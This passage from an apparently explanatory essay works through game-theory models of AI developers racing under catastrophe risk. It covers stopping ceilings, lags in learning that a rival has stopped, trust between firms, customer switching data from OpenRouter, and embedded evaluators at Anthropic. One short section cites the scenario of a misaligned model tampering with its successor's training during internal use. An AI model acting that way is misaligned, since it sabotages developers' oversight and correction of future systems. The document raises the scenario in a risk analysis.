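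The ceiling does not depend on A₀, which sets the size of the prize, because a market ten times as large gives a firm ten times as much to gain and ten times as much to lose. It depends on how steeply profit rises with a lead. In another example, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms compete on quantity, with better technology lowering their costs. There, a larger market lowers the ceiling, because firms that already have wide profit margins gain proportionally less from cutting costs further. With one of their sets of values, raising the parameter for market size from 5 to 8 lowers the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.12.

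These examples give little support to the idea that AI companies will take more risk just because the industry is growing. Growing demand would push the frontier further only if it made profits more sensitive to technology, for instance by letting the leader take most of the new business.

### Nothing left to lose

In all these examples, a higher hazard rate makes firms stop earlier, because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also considered a version in which the hazard stays at the level set by the frontier even after both firms have stopped. A steady profit π is then worth π/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate.

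Suppose r and the hazard rate are both 0.1, so each unit of yearly profit is worth 5 today. If further development raised the hazard rate to 0.12, that value would fall to about 4.55, a loss of 9%. If the hazard rate were already 0.3, a unit of yearly profit would be worth only 2.5, and the same increase of 0.02 would reduce that value by less than 5%. A firm that already faces a higher hazard has less to lose, so it needs a smaller reward to take on more risk.

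When both firms are level at technology x, the condition for stopping becomes

∂ log π/∂x ≤ λ′(x)/(r + λ(x))

where λ′(x) is the rate at which the hazard grows as the technology advances. A constant hazard makes the right-hand side zero, however severe that hazard is, so it gives firms no reason to stop. If the hazard rises by the same amount at every level of technology, the right-hand side shrinks and the ceiling moves up. Fudenberg and Koh called this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

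The reversal can be large in the score contest. With the values in the table, γ = 0 and a discount rate of 10%, the ceiling is 1.01 whether or not the danger outlasts development. Adding 0.1 to the hazard rate at every level of technology lowers the ceiling to zero if stopping ends the danger, so the firms never begin, but raises it to about 2.75 if the danger persists. With γ = 1 and persistent danger there is no ceiling, because the right-hand side of the condition never reaches 0.4, while a firm level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 0.8 by advancing.

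Which version suits AI depends on the source of the danger. A halt removes the danger of training a system that turns out to be uncontrollable, but not the danger from systems that already exist, which people can misuse, for example. In the second case, convincing self-interested developers that a disaster is likely whatever they do could make them race harder. Evidence that the next step would add greatly to the danger should make them race less hard.

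### How strongly AI customers respond to a better model

Data from one part of the AI market suggest that customers respond strongly to a lead. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. Zhang, Zhang and Xu reconstructed weekly sales of each model version, mainly from archived copies of the site, and matched them to test scores, prices and other features published by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation.

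Zhang and colleagues combined the test scores into a single measure of capability, expressed in standard deviations across the models on sale. One standard deviation is a typical distance between a model and the average. They estimated how a version's share of traffic varied with its capability, allowing for price, speed and several other features. They compared versions made by the same company so that a brand's popularity wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of capability. The estimate covers 261 versions between February 2024 and May 2026.

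The estimated coefficient is 2.74, with a standard error of 0.37, so a version that is one standard deviation more capable has about fifteen times the share of an otherwise similar one. Zhang and colleagues used the many-product form of the same logistic curve, so their coefficient corresponds to γ. In a market with only two models, identical except in capability, the more capable one would have a 57% share with a lead of 0.1 standard deviations, 66% with a lead of 0.25, and 94% with a lead of one. The average capability of the paid models in use rose by roughly one standard deviation a year, so a lead of 0.25 equals about three months of progress.

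Putting these figures into the score contest gives a rough estimate of the pressure on developers. With γ = 2.74 per year of progress, a firm level with one rival could increase its profit at a rate of about 1.37 a year just by taking customers from that rival. It would stop only if the hazard rate were at least that high, or about a 75% chance of disaster within a year. The real pressure is probably weaker, since this estimate treats share of traffic as profit, ignores the cost of development and gives the firm's customers only one alternative. But it would have to be far weaker before a modest risk of disaster made a self-interested firm stop.

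Some checks suggest that the coefficient is roughly right for this marketplace. More capable models might also be more reliable, so customers who seem to be responding to capability may partly be responding to reliability. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for changes in each company's appeal from quarter to quarter, the coefficient moved by only 5%. Measuring capability with narrower sets of tests lowered it by 10% to 30%. They also used their estimates to predict how quickly leading models would lose their share in twelve uses. The predictions were close on average, but clearly off for translation.

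The strength of the response varies between uses. In programming the coefficient is about 3.0, and a leading version's share of that use halves in nine weeks. In role-play the coefficient is 2.2, and the share halves in about seven months. For trivia questions the coefficient is 0.5 and can't be distinguished from zero. A company that sells mainly to programmers therefore faces more pressure to stay ahead than one whose customers want light conversation. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use.

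OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. They only have to edit one line of code, and many chose the service for that reason. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or another consumer product directly. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have built and tested systems around one model to switch more slowly. Even OpenRouter's customers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a change in the alternatives.

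Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter data with records of business customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found more signs of friction. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still gave one model more than 90% of their usage. They were mostly trying out alternatives, Demirer and colleagues concluded. The data don't show how readily such a firm would move its main work if a rival model pulled ahead.

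They also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from earlier Sonnet models. If that were typical, much of a company's gain from a better model would come from its own older products, and a lead would threaten its rivals less. Across the leading versions in their own data, Zhang and colleagues attributed about four-fifths of the lost share to rivals' newer models, and between a tenth and a third to the same company's newer models. These estimates come from different methods, so they need not add up to the whole. Customers therefore seem to have some loyalty to a company, but not enough to protect it much for long.

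Other figures from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly positions change. None of the ten most used models in Demirer and colleagues' data for December 2025 had been on the market that February. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reported that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price had risen from two to eight in three years, and that developers stayed in this group for only a few months. It also warned that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

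Price can also overcome switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, despite costing several times as much as open ones. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of the traffic, although their total usage was still growing. The two figures cover different groups of models, and a shift towards cheaper models is not the same as a shift towards more capable ones. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that customers are locked in.

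No one has measured how much capability a developer gains by accepting more risk. Zhang and colleagues estimated how customers respond to capability, whereas τ in the shared-disaster game describes how they respond to the products of risk-taking. If 10 percentage points of extra risk raised capability by 0.1 standard deviations, Zhang and colleagues' coefficient would imply a τ of about 0.36, and each firm in the game would take a risk of about 27%. If the same extra risk raised capability by 0.25 standard deviations, τ would be about 0.15 and each firm's risk would be about 71%. Customers would be equally eager for better models in both cases, but the race would be far more dangerous in the second because cutting corners on safety would add more capability.

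## Learning late that a rival has stopped

The stopping ceiling T^R holds only if each firm sees immediately that its rival has stopped. If the rival finds out late, it may keep racing for weeks or years after the first firm stops. In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much this delay matters.

In their version, when a firm stops, its rival receives a signal after a random lag. The signal arrives at a constant rate ω per unit of time, so the average lag is 1/ω. The rival then knows for certain that the firm has stopped, but not when. Until the signal arrives, the rival can't be sure whether the firm is still developing or has already stopped.

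A real developer that stopped would have strong reason to announce it, but one that hadn't stopped might make the same announcement in the hope of getting its rival to stop. The lag is therefore best understood as the time a rival needs to verify that the developer has stopped, which may be much longer than the time it takes to hear the announcement.

### What happens to the firm that stops first

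In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm at technology level x whose rival is at level y earns a profit of e^(αx − βy). A firm advances one level per unit of time while it is developing, so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. The hazard rate is a constant λ while either firm is developing and zero once both have stopped.

The example assumes that λ is greater than α, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too, and T^R is zero. Two firms that could see each other would therefore both stop immediately, and any development beyond that point results from the lag.

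The numbers are r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. They are illustrative, not estimates. If r means a discount rate of 10% a year, the unit of time is a year, and a hazard rate of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of further development. (These values break one of the paper's stated conditions, that r exceed α − β, but the formulas below don't need it.)

Suppose firms A and B each earn 1 a year. A stops today, and B finds out exactly one year later. Meanwhile, A's technology is frozen while B's improves, so A's profit falls to 0.78 a year and B's rises to 1.65. The hazard also continues, because B is still advancing the frontier. The firms have only a 37% chance of surviving the year. If they do, B learns that A has stopped and stops too, the hazard ends, and A goes on earning 0.78 a year.

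All this is worth about 3.1 to A today, with 0.5 from the year of waiting and 2.6 from the safe years that may follow. If both firms had stopped today, each would have earned a safe profit of 1 a year, worth 10.

### When stopping first beats racing forever

Whether A should stop depends on what it would get by continuing. If both firms race until disaster strikes, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce its present value at rate r + λ. Per unit of current profit, racing forever is worth

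V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β)

which is 1.18 in the example.

A firm that stops first sees its profit decline at rate β, and discounts it at r + λ, until the news arrives. From then on its profit is safe, and each unit of it is worth 1/r. Averaging over all the possible lags gives

V_S = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β)

If the news never arrives, ω is zero and stopping first is worth only 0.74, less than racing. If it arrives immediately, stopping first is worth 1/r, or 10. Multiplying out the condition V_S > V_R and cancelling terms leaves

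ω(λ − α + β)/r > α

so stopping first is better than racing forever when ω exceeds

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β)

In the example, ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If r is a yearly rate, stopping first is worthwhile unless the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

| Average lag | Chance that the news arrives before a disaster | Value of stopping first | Value of continuing until news arrives, if the rival has just stopped |
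|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 6% | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 years | 33% | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 year | 50% | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 92% | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| 1 week | 98% | 9.77 | 9.90 |

A firm would stop here even though the news has only a one-in-sixteen chance of reaching its rival before a disaster. Racing forever is worth less than an eighth as much as a joint stop, so even a small chance of ending the race is worth the sacrifice.

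When ω is below ω̄, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to continue until it receives news of a stop, neither gains by stopping at any date. Fudenberg and Koh stress that this is the worst equilibrium, not the only one. Both firms planning to stop today is also an equilibrium, even if no news ever arrives, because each expects the other to have stopped already and so gains nothing by continuing. A long lag therefore allows racing until disaster but doesn't guarantee it if the firms are certain of each other's rationality.

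The formula for ω̄ also implies that patient firms can tolerate a longer lag, because they place more value on the safe years after a joint stop. Halving r to 5% a year doubles the tolerable average to 30 years. Firms can also tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, because the added danger reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping first. Raising λ from 1 to 2 extends the tolerable average from 15 years to 35. At the original r and α, a one-year average lag would be too long only if the combined loss λ − α + β were as small as 0.05, for example with λ = 0.52 and β = 0.03. Racing forever would then be only slightly worse for the firms than stopping first.

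### A fixed lag is harder to tolerate

The figure of 15 years owes a lot to the assumption that the news can arrive at any moment. Even with a 15-year average, there is a 6% chance that it arrives within the first year, while the firms may still be there to benefit. If the lag is always the same length L, there is no such chance, and the tolerable lag is much shorter. Replacing the random lag in Fudenberg and Koh's example with a fixed one, which they did not do, gives a longest tolerable lag of

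L = ln[(r + λ − α + β)(λ + β)/(rα)] / (r + λ + β)

or about 2.3 years. A more dangerous technology no longer reliably helps either. The limit is 2.1 years at λ = 0.6, 2.3 years at λ = 1 and 1.9 years at λ = 2, because beyond a certain point the main effect of a higher hazard is that fewer firms survive the wait.

An inspection every three years is thus quite different from monitoring that takes three years on average but might succeed tomorrow. In this example, two firms that always learned of a stop exactly three years later could be stuck in a race to ruin, but if the delay were random and averaged three years, no equilibrium would have them race forever. In either case, a lag of a few weeks or months would not sustain an endless race between two firms that trusted each other's rationality.

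### Each firm wants the other to go first

A shorter lag can still do harm. When news is fast enough to make stopping first better than racing forever, stopping second is better still. With an average lag of one month, the firm that stops first expects 9.06, while a firm whose rival has just stopped expects 9.60 if it continues until it hears (last two columns of the table), because it gains about a month of progress on a rival that has stopped. Both firms may therefore keep racing, each hoping the other will stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

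The holdout stays short because faster news reduces the advantage of going second but not the rate at which firms lose value by holding out. While both firms continue, each loses value at a rate of (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 a year in the example. With an average lag of one month, the advantage of going second is 0.54, which a firm loses in about 26 days of joint delay, so no firm would plan to hold out for years to gain it.

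Fudenberg and Koh used this argument to bound how far the frontier can go past T^R. If ω is large enough, the expected overshoot in every equilibrium is at most a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ω. The proof requires that a rival's progress always hurts, and that neither the hazard nor this competitive harm grows without limit. In the example, the bound applies when ω is above about 18.3, which means an average lag of less than 20 days.

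Even then, the limit is loose. If news takes a week on average, the limit allows an expected overshoot of up to five months and a chance of disaster of up to 34%. If news takes a day, these fall to about 15 days and 4%. The true figures may be much lower, since the proof covers the least favourable equilibrium and uses some rough approximations. For average lags between 20 days and 15 years, Fudenberg and Koh proved that the firms in this example always stop eventually, but gave no limit on how long that takes.

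### When the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped and its rival found out, the rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm is rational with probability p and is otherwise a "crazy" type that never stops. Examples would be a developer that dismissed the danger entirely or a government determined to win whatever the consequences. Neither firm knows the other's type, and the two types are independent.

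This doubt affects even a joint stop on an agreed date. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today. If A keeps its word, it gets 10 if B is rational and also stops, but 0.74 if B is crazy and continues. A could instead keep developing until it has proof that B has stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh call waiting to verify. It would then get 1.18 if B were crazy, because it would still be racing. If B were rational, A would get the amount in the last column of the earlier table, which is less than 10 because the danger continues while A waits.

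Waiting to verify saves A 0.44 when B is crazy. When B is rational, it costs A

10 − V_W = 5/(ω + 0.6)

where V_W is the value in that last column. This cost is 3.1 if proof takes a year on average and about 0.4 if it takes a month. Faster news therefore makes waiting to verify more attractive, and an agreement to stop on trust becomes harder to keep. A joint stop is an equilibrium only if the odds that B is rational, ℓ = p/(1 − p), are at least 0.44 divided by this cost.

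A firm can also stop first, without an agreed date, and hope that a rational rival follows once it finds out. This is better than racing forever if the odds that the rival follows are at least 0.44/(V_S − 1.18). Faster news raises V_S, which lowers the trust required, but it has the opposite effect when the firms stop on an agreed date.

When a joint stop requires less trust than stopping first, there are three zones. At low trust, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, a joint stop and racing forever are both equilibria. At high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so the firms can't be certain to race forever. If news takes two years on average, trust is low when a firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, and high when it thinks the likelihood is more than 17%.

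Fudenberg and Koh showed that even when trust is high, two rational firms may still race forever. The probability of this is up to (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the actual odds and ℓ̄ is the minimum odds for stopping first. It is at most 25% when the odds are twice the minimum, and at most 1% when they are ten times the minimum.

### How faster news can make things worse

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09. As news speeds up, the joint stop ceases to be an equilibrium when ω reaches about 0.43, but stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until ω reaches about 1.79. If ω is a yearly rate, these values correspond to average lags of 2.3 years and 6.7 months. Between them, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to three lags.

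| Average lag | Racing forever | Joint stop today | Waiting to verify | Stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | A joint stop is possible |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Every equilibrium is a race to ruin |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | A certain race to ruin is ruled out |

Keeping the agreement is worth more than waiting to verify when the lag is three years, but less when it is one year, so the agreement collapses at the shorter lag. One year is still too long for a firm to want to stop first. With a three-month lag, stopping first is better than racing forever, but the formula still gives a chance of up to 56% that two rational firms never stop. Instant news would lower that limit only to 30%.

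A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none. But this example offers little reason to keep stops hard to verify. Odds of 0.09 mean that a firm thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational, so the chance that both firms are rational is less than 1%. In all other cases at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain however fast the news is. With the other parameters at these values, faster news creates an inevitable race to ruin only if the probability of a rational rival is between about 7% and 12%.

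Making the technology less dangerous by lowering λ from 1 to 0.6, with all else unchanged, moves the range to between about 34% and 42%. That is still narrow, but a developer might plausibly have such doubts about a foreign rival. The case therefore deserves more attention than it did with the original numbers, although nobody has measured how much AI developers trust each other in this sense.

Fast news is less of a risk when firms trust each other more. If each firm in the original example thinks the other is equally likely to be rational or crazy, an agreed joint stop fails when news takes less than about a month on average, because each firm loses so little by waiting for proof. But when news is that fast, stopping first is clearly worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 0.3%.

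Slowing news that is already slow doesn't help either. When the average lag exceeds 1/β, or four years in the example, the main temptation is now to stop slightly later than agreed rather than to wait for proof. The gains and losses from a slight delay don't depend on the speed of news, so the trust needed for a joint stop stays at odds of 0.074, or a probability of about 7%, even if the lag grows longer.

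### How patient players cope with late news

Economists studied late information long before anyone modeled AI races, mainly in repeated games. The best-known results on these games, the folk theorems, show that players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, including full cooperation. The usual proofs assume that everyone learns what happened in a round as soon as it ends.

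Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, showed that cooperation can survive without that assumption. In the simplest case, all news arrives within a known number of rounds. Suppose two firms each make a decision every day and always learn of the other's decision in less than a week. They can treat the Mondays as one game, the Tuesdays as another, and so on. On a Monday they respond only to what happened on earlier Mondays, which both know about by then. Each of the seven games works as if there were no lag, except that its rounds are a week apart.

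The longer it takes to discover a defection, the more patient the players must be to sustain cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a defector gains 1.4 a round before discovery and loses 1.8 a round afterwards. If discovery takes one round, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to deter a developer that values each round at 44% or more of the one before. If discovery takes ten rounds, that figure rises to 92%.

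Some news may take much longer than usual or never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues dealt with this by having players wait until everyone has probably seen the evidence before anyone acts on it. If one player retaliated as soon as it received bad news, another that hadn't yet seen it might mistake the retaliation for an unprovoked attack. For two players, waiting is enough if the evidence is almost always accurate when it arrives. When the evidence is noisier, players in their proof exchange messages every round and stop cooperating if their reports disagree.

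Their players also learn which round each piece of news refers to. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when. Not knowing the date has a limited effect, because beyond T^R a firm wants to stop as soon as it hears the news, whenever its rival stopped.

A more important difference from a repeated game is that a disaster before the rival responds would also destroy the firm's future payoffs. In a repeated game, a sufficiently patient player hardly cares about losses during the lag, because the rest of the future outweighs them. Here, patience can give a firm a reason to stop, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a disaster before its rival finds out. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, even a firm with a discount rate close to zero would get only 44% of the value of an immediate joint stop if it stopped first and the lag averaged one year.

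Patience may also not be enough to sustain cooperation when firms are slowing down rather than stopping, because a firm can secretly speed up and keep the lead it gains. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that a slower pace is therefore harder to sustain the longer rivals take to notice.

### When late information supports cooperation

Late information can help partners cooperate when their evidence about each other's actions is unreliable. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is reported. If partners can see each other's actions perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they see only imperfect evidence, the effects can differ, and reporting the evidence sooner can make cooperation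 harder.

The reason is that punishment can fall on the innocent. Members of a price-fixing cartel may see their sales fall without knowing whether a partner has cheated or demand has dropped. Cheating is profitable if they never retaliate, but retaliating will sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated. If they review several months of evidence at once, they can deter cheating throughout that time with fewer mistaken price wars.

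*Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) puts this into a formula. In each period, a firm chooses high or low effort for a product, and customers buy only if they expect high effort. Low effort saves the firm G but raises the chance of a bad product from p to q (p here is unrelated to trust). The quality of each product becomes public after a lag.

Consider first what happens without a lag. To deter low effort, customers must respond to a bad product with a loss of business X that is large enough to cancel the saving, so (q − p)X = G. But a firm that always makes a high effort still produces a bad product with probability p. It therefore loses pX in an average period, which equals G/(q/p − 1). If high effort with full custom is worth 1 a period, the most that the firm can earn is

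v = 1 − G/(q/p − 1)

With a lag, the loss shrinks:

v = 1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1)

where E is the expected discounted waiting time before any news arrives. In effect, the firm pays the cost of deterrence once per waiting time instead of once per product.

For example, let G be 0.5, p be 10% and q be 40%. A very patient firm earns 0.83 a period if customers learn the quality immediately, 0.92 if they learn it one period late, and 0.96 if three periods late. As the lag grows and the firm becomes more patient, its payoff approaches 1.

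A variable lag is worse than a fixed one of the same average length. If the news in this example arrives immediately half the time and two periods late the other half, the average lag is still one period, but the payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.90. Obara and Bhaskar's formula depends on how long customers wait before any news arrives, and that wait tends to be shorter when the lag varies, because news about different products overlaps. In the stopping game, a variable lag is better than a fixed one, since an early signal may arrive before a disaster.

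Late information doesn't always help, even in ordinary business relationships. In *Information and Intertemporal Signal Garbling in Relational Contract*, Fong and Li (2009) studied employers who reward workers based on imperfect evidence of their effort. In their model, collecting evidence over several periods and then revealing all of it makes the relationship less efficient, contrary to the earlier result for partnerships.

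None of this applies directly to *Racing to Ruin*, where signals are always correct, so there are no false alarms for a lag to prevent. It could apply to an agreement between AI developers to slow down. Evidence that a rival had broken the agreement might consist of rumours, hiring patterns or electricity use, and a developer that reacted to every rumour might restart a race over nothing. That would be a reason to collect evidence for a while before responding. But in Obara and Bhaskar's model, low effort only produces a bad product, and the firm still has its whole future business to lose when the news comes out. A developer that broke the agreement might cause a disaster before anyone could respond, so waiting for better evidence would carry a danger that cartels and manufacturers don't face.

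## Progress hidden until deployment

An agreement to slow down gives firms more ways to cheat than an agreement to stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up, slow down, pause and restart at any time, and worked out the conditions under which two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government enforcement.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety level. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may grow with the gap, and a disaster ends the profits of both. A pause removes the danger only once safety has caught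 up.

Suppose g is 0.5 and a firm starts at the safety level. If it races for one unit of time, it ends up 0.5 above safety and must then pause for another unit to be safe again. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability and safety advance together.

As in the example of the firm that stops first, a firm at capability x with a rival at y earns e^(αx − βy). Here α is greater than β, so both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

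### Two cutoffs and three regions

The results are easiest to see when the hazard above safety is a constant λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, compared with g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and costs λ in danger. Below a hazard of

(1 − g)(α − β)

firms do better racing together than pacing together, and no promise to pace can last. Each firm can secure at least the value of a joint race simply by racing, whatever its rival does.

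The other cutoff concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets nothing in return from its rival, but it avoids the hazard. That is worthwhile if the hazard exceeds

(1 − g)α

This cutoff is higher because the leader slows down alone. When both firms slow down, each is partly compensated by its rival's slower progress.

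| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

If the hazard rises with distance from safety, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the safety level worth the same to the firms. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9.

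That example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and both racing and pacing are equilibria. One firm is at the safety level and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit. It gets 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it won't slow down for a rival that is certain to race. If the rival were going to pace after catching up, the leader would get about 0.370 by slowing down. Both firms would gain from a pacing arrangement, but neither can create one alone.

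The "No" for racing in the last row depends on the table's use of Markov perfect equilibrium. In this demanding kind of equilibrium, each firm's choice is based only on current capabilities and safety, and it must be the firm's best choice from every possible position, including those where one firm leads. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, but when two firms are exactly level, neither can do so alone because the other still pushes the frontier forward. When Fudenberg and Koh added a deployment lag, they used the less demanding Nash equilibrium, under which a joint race by two level firms is an equilibrium at any hazard and any lag. Great danger therefore makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

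### What a deployment lag adds

The model now includes a deployment lag, L. In this model, a capability endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Firms A and B have been pacing, and A secretly starts to race today.

For a time L, B sees nothing unusual. Then A's first faster-than-agreed models come out and B starts racing too, but B's faster models take a further L to reach the market. By then A has a lead of L(1 − g), which B can never close because A is already going as fast as any firm can.

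The wait for extra profit doesn't discourage A from breaking the agreement. Nothing A does today can change its profits before L has passed, so the reward for keeping the agreement is delayed just as long. The delay in A's earnings therefore doesn't offset the harm the lag does by hiding A's progress.

Fudenberg and Koh proved that the effect of the lag depends on the same two cutoffs. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag permits pacing, since breaking the agreement pays even if the rival responds at once. If it is at or above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, since breaking the agreement doesn't pay even if the rival never responds. In between, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag L*. The threat that sustains it is a permanent race. Each firm paces for as long as it has seen only pacing, and otherwise races for good. (The proof for the middle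 case also requires that the hazard stay below the upper cutoff at every distance from safety.)

With a constant hazard, a firm that keeps the agreement gets

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

per unit of current profit, leaving out the profits of the first L, which it can't affect. A firm that breaks the agreement gets

C(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The term 1/b is the value of racing against a rival that responds at once, and 1/a is the value of racing against one that never responds. The maximum lag L* is the one at which C(L) equals P.

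### A worked case

The following calculation is not in the paper. It keeps the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 but uses a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.4. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L), which rises to 0.4 when L is about 0.61.

| Lag L | Lead gained | Value of breaking the agreement | Does pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
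| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | Only just |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.410 | No |
| Rival never responds | No limit | 0.417 | No |

Cheating gains only about 4% here even if it is never punished, and it loses 14% if it is punished at once. The maximum lag rises quickly with the hazard, from 0.20 at λ = 0.7 to 0.87 at λ = 0.95, and at λ = 1 there is no maximum. Faster safety work also helps sustain pacing. If g were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so pacing would hold at any lag when the hazard is 0.9.

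If a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, r = 3 makes each time unit in this example 30 years long, so the maximum lag is about 18 years. But on this scale the hazard is only 3% a year, and a firm that races against a stationary rival sees its profit grow by about 7% a year, which is slow for AI.

For a faster market, with time measured in years, let r be 0.1, g 0.5, α 1 and β 0.95. A year of racing now multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival cuts the firm's profit by 61%. The maximum lag is 3.3 years if the hazard above safety is 20% a year, and seven and a half months if it is 5% a year.

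If profits are about twice as sensitive to capability, with α at 2 and β at 1.95, the two limits fall to 1.4 years and about three and a half months. Demand friction therefore also lets firms tolerate longer secrecy, because a hidden lead is worth less when customers respond weakly to it. If customers moved quickly to the best model, firms would need to learn of each other's progress within months.

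An agreement can also come too late. With the same yearly values (α = 1 and a hazard of 5%), two evenly matched firms that could see each other perfectly would pause for up to about 4.6 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, both would prefer to race, because during the pause they would still face the danger and would also give up growth.

### If the danger starts inside the company

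The assumption that a hidden model endangers nobody is hard to defend for advanced AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training.

Suppose a capability is dangerous as soon as it exists but still earns nothing until it is deployed. A firm that races secretly then risks a disaster before it has gained anything. In the yearly example with a hazard of 20%, secret racing is then never worthwhile, however long the lag. With a hazard of 5%, the maximum lag rises only from about seven and a half months to eight and a half.

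Danger inside firms can make them more honest with each other, but only if the danger is large and they recognise it. This danger also makes any breach worse for everyone else, because a disaster could happen before outsiders know that a firm has sped up.

### How late outsiders learn about internal progress

Fudenberg and Koh introduced the lag to reflect the gap between what AI companies have built and what they have released, citing a May 2026 risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR has since studied how fast Anthropic's internal research is moving, and its findings suggest that a lag of the same length now hides more progress than it used to.

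White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarised METR's main finding in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, a six-month lag would hide about as much progress on these tasks as a one-year lag did before. The finding doesn't measure the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

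METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a pacing agreement had depended on that threshold, rivals would have waited sixteen weeks to learn from an outside reviewer that Anthropic might have crossed it.

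Sixteen weeks is well under the 3.3-year limit in the yearly example but slightly over the shortest limit, which is about three and a half months. These numbers are too hypothetical to establish whether the real lag is short enough, but delays of this size could matter if the hazard is modest and customers switch quickly.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, with access to models and records that the public can't see. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the lag by tracking internal research.

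In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the six-member team's conclusions. It can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

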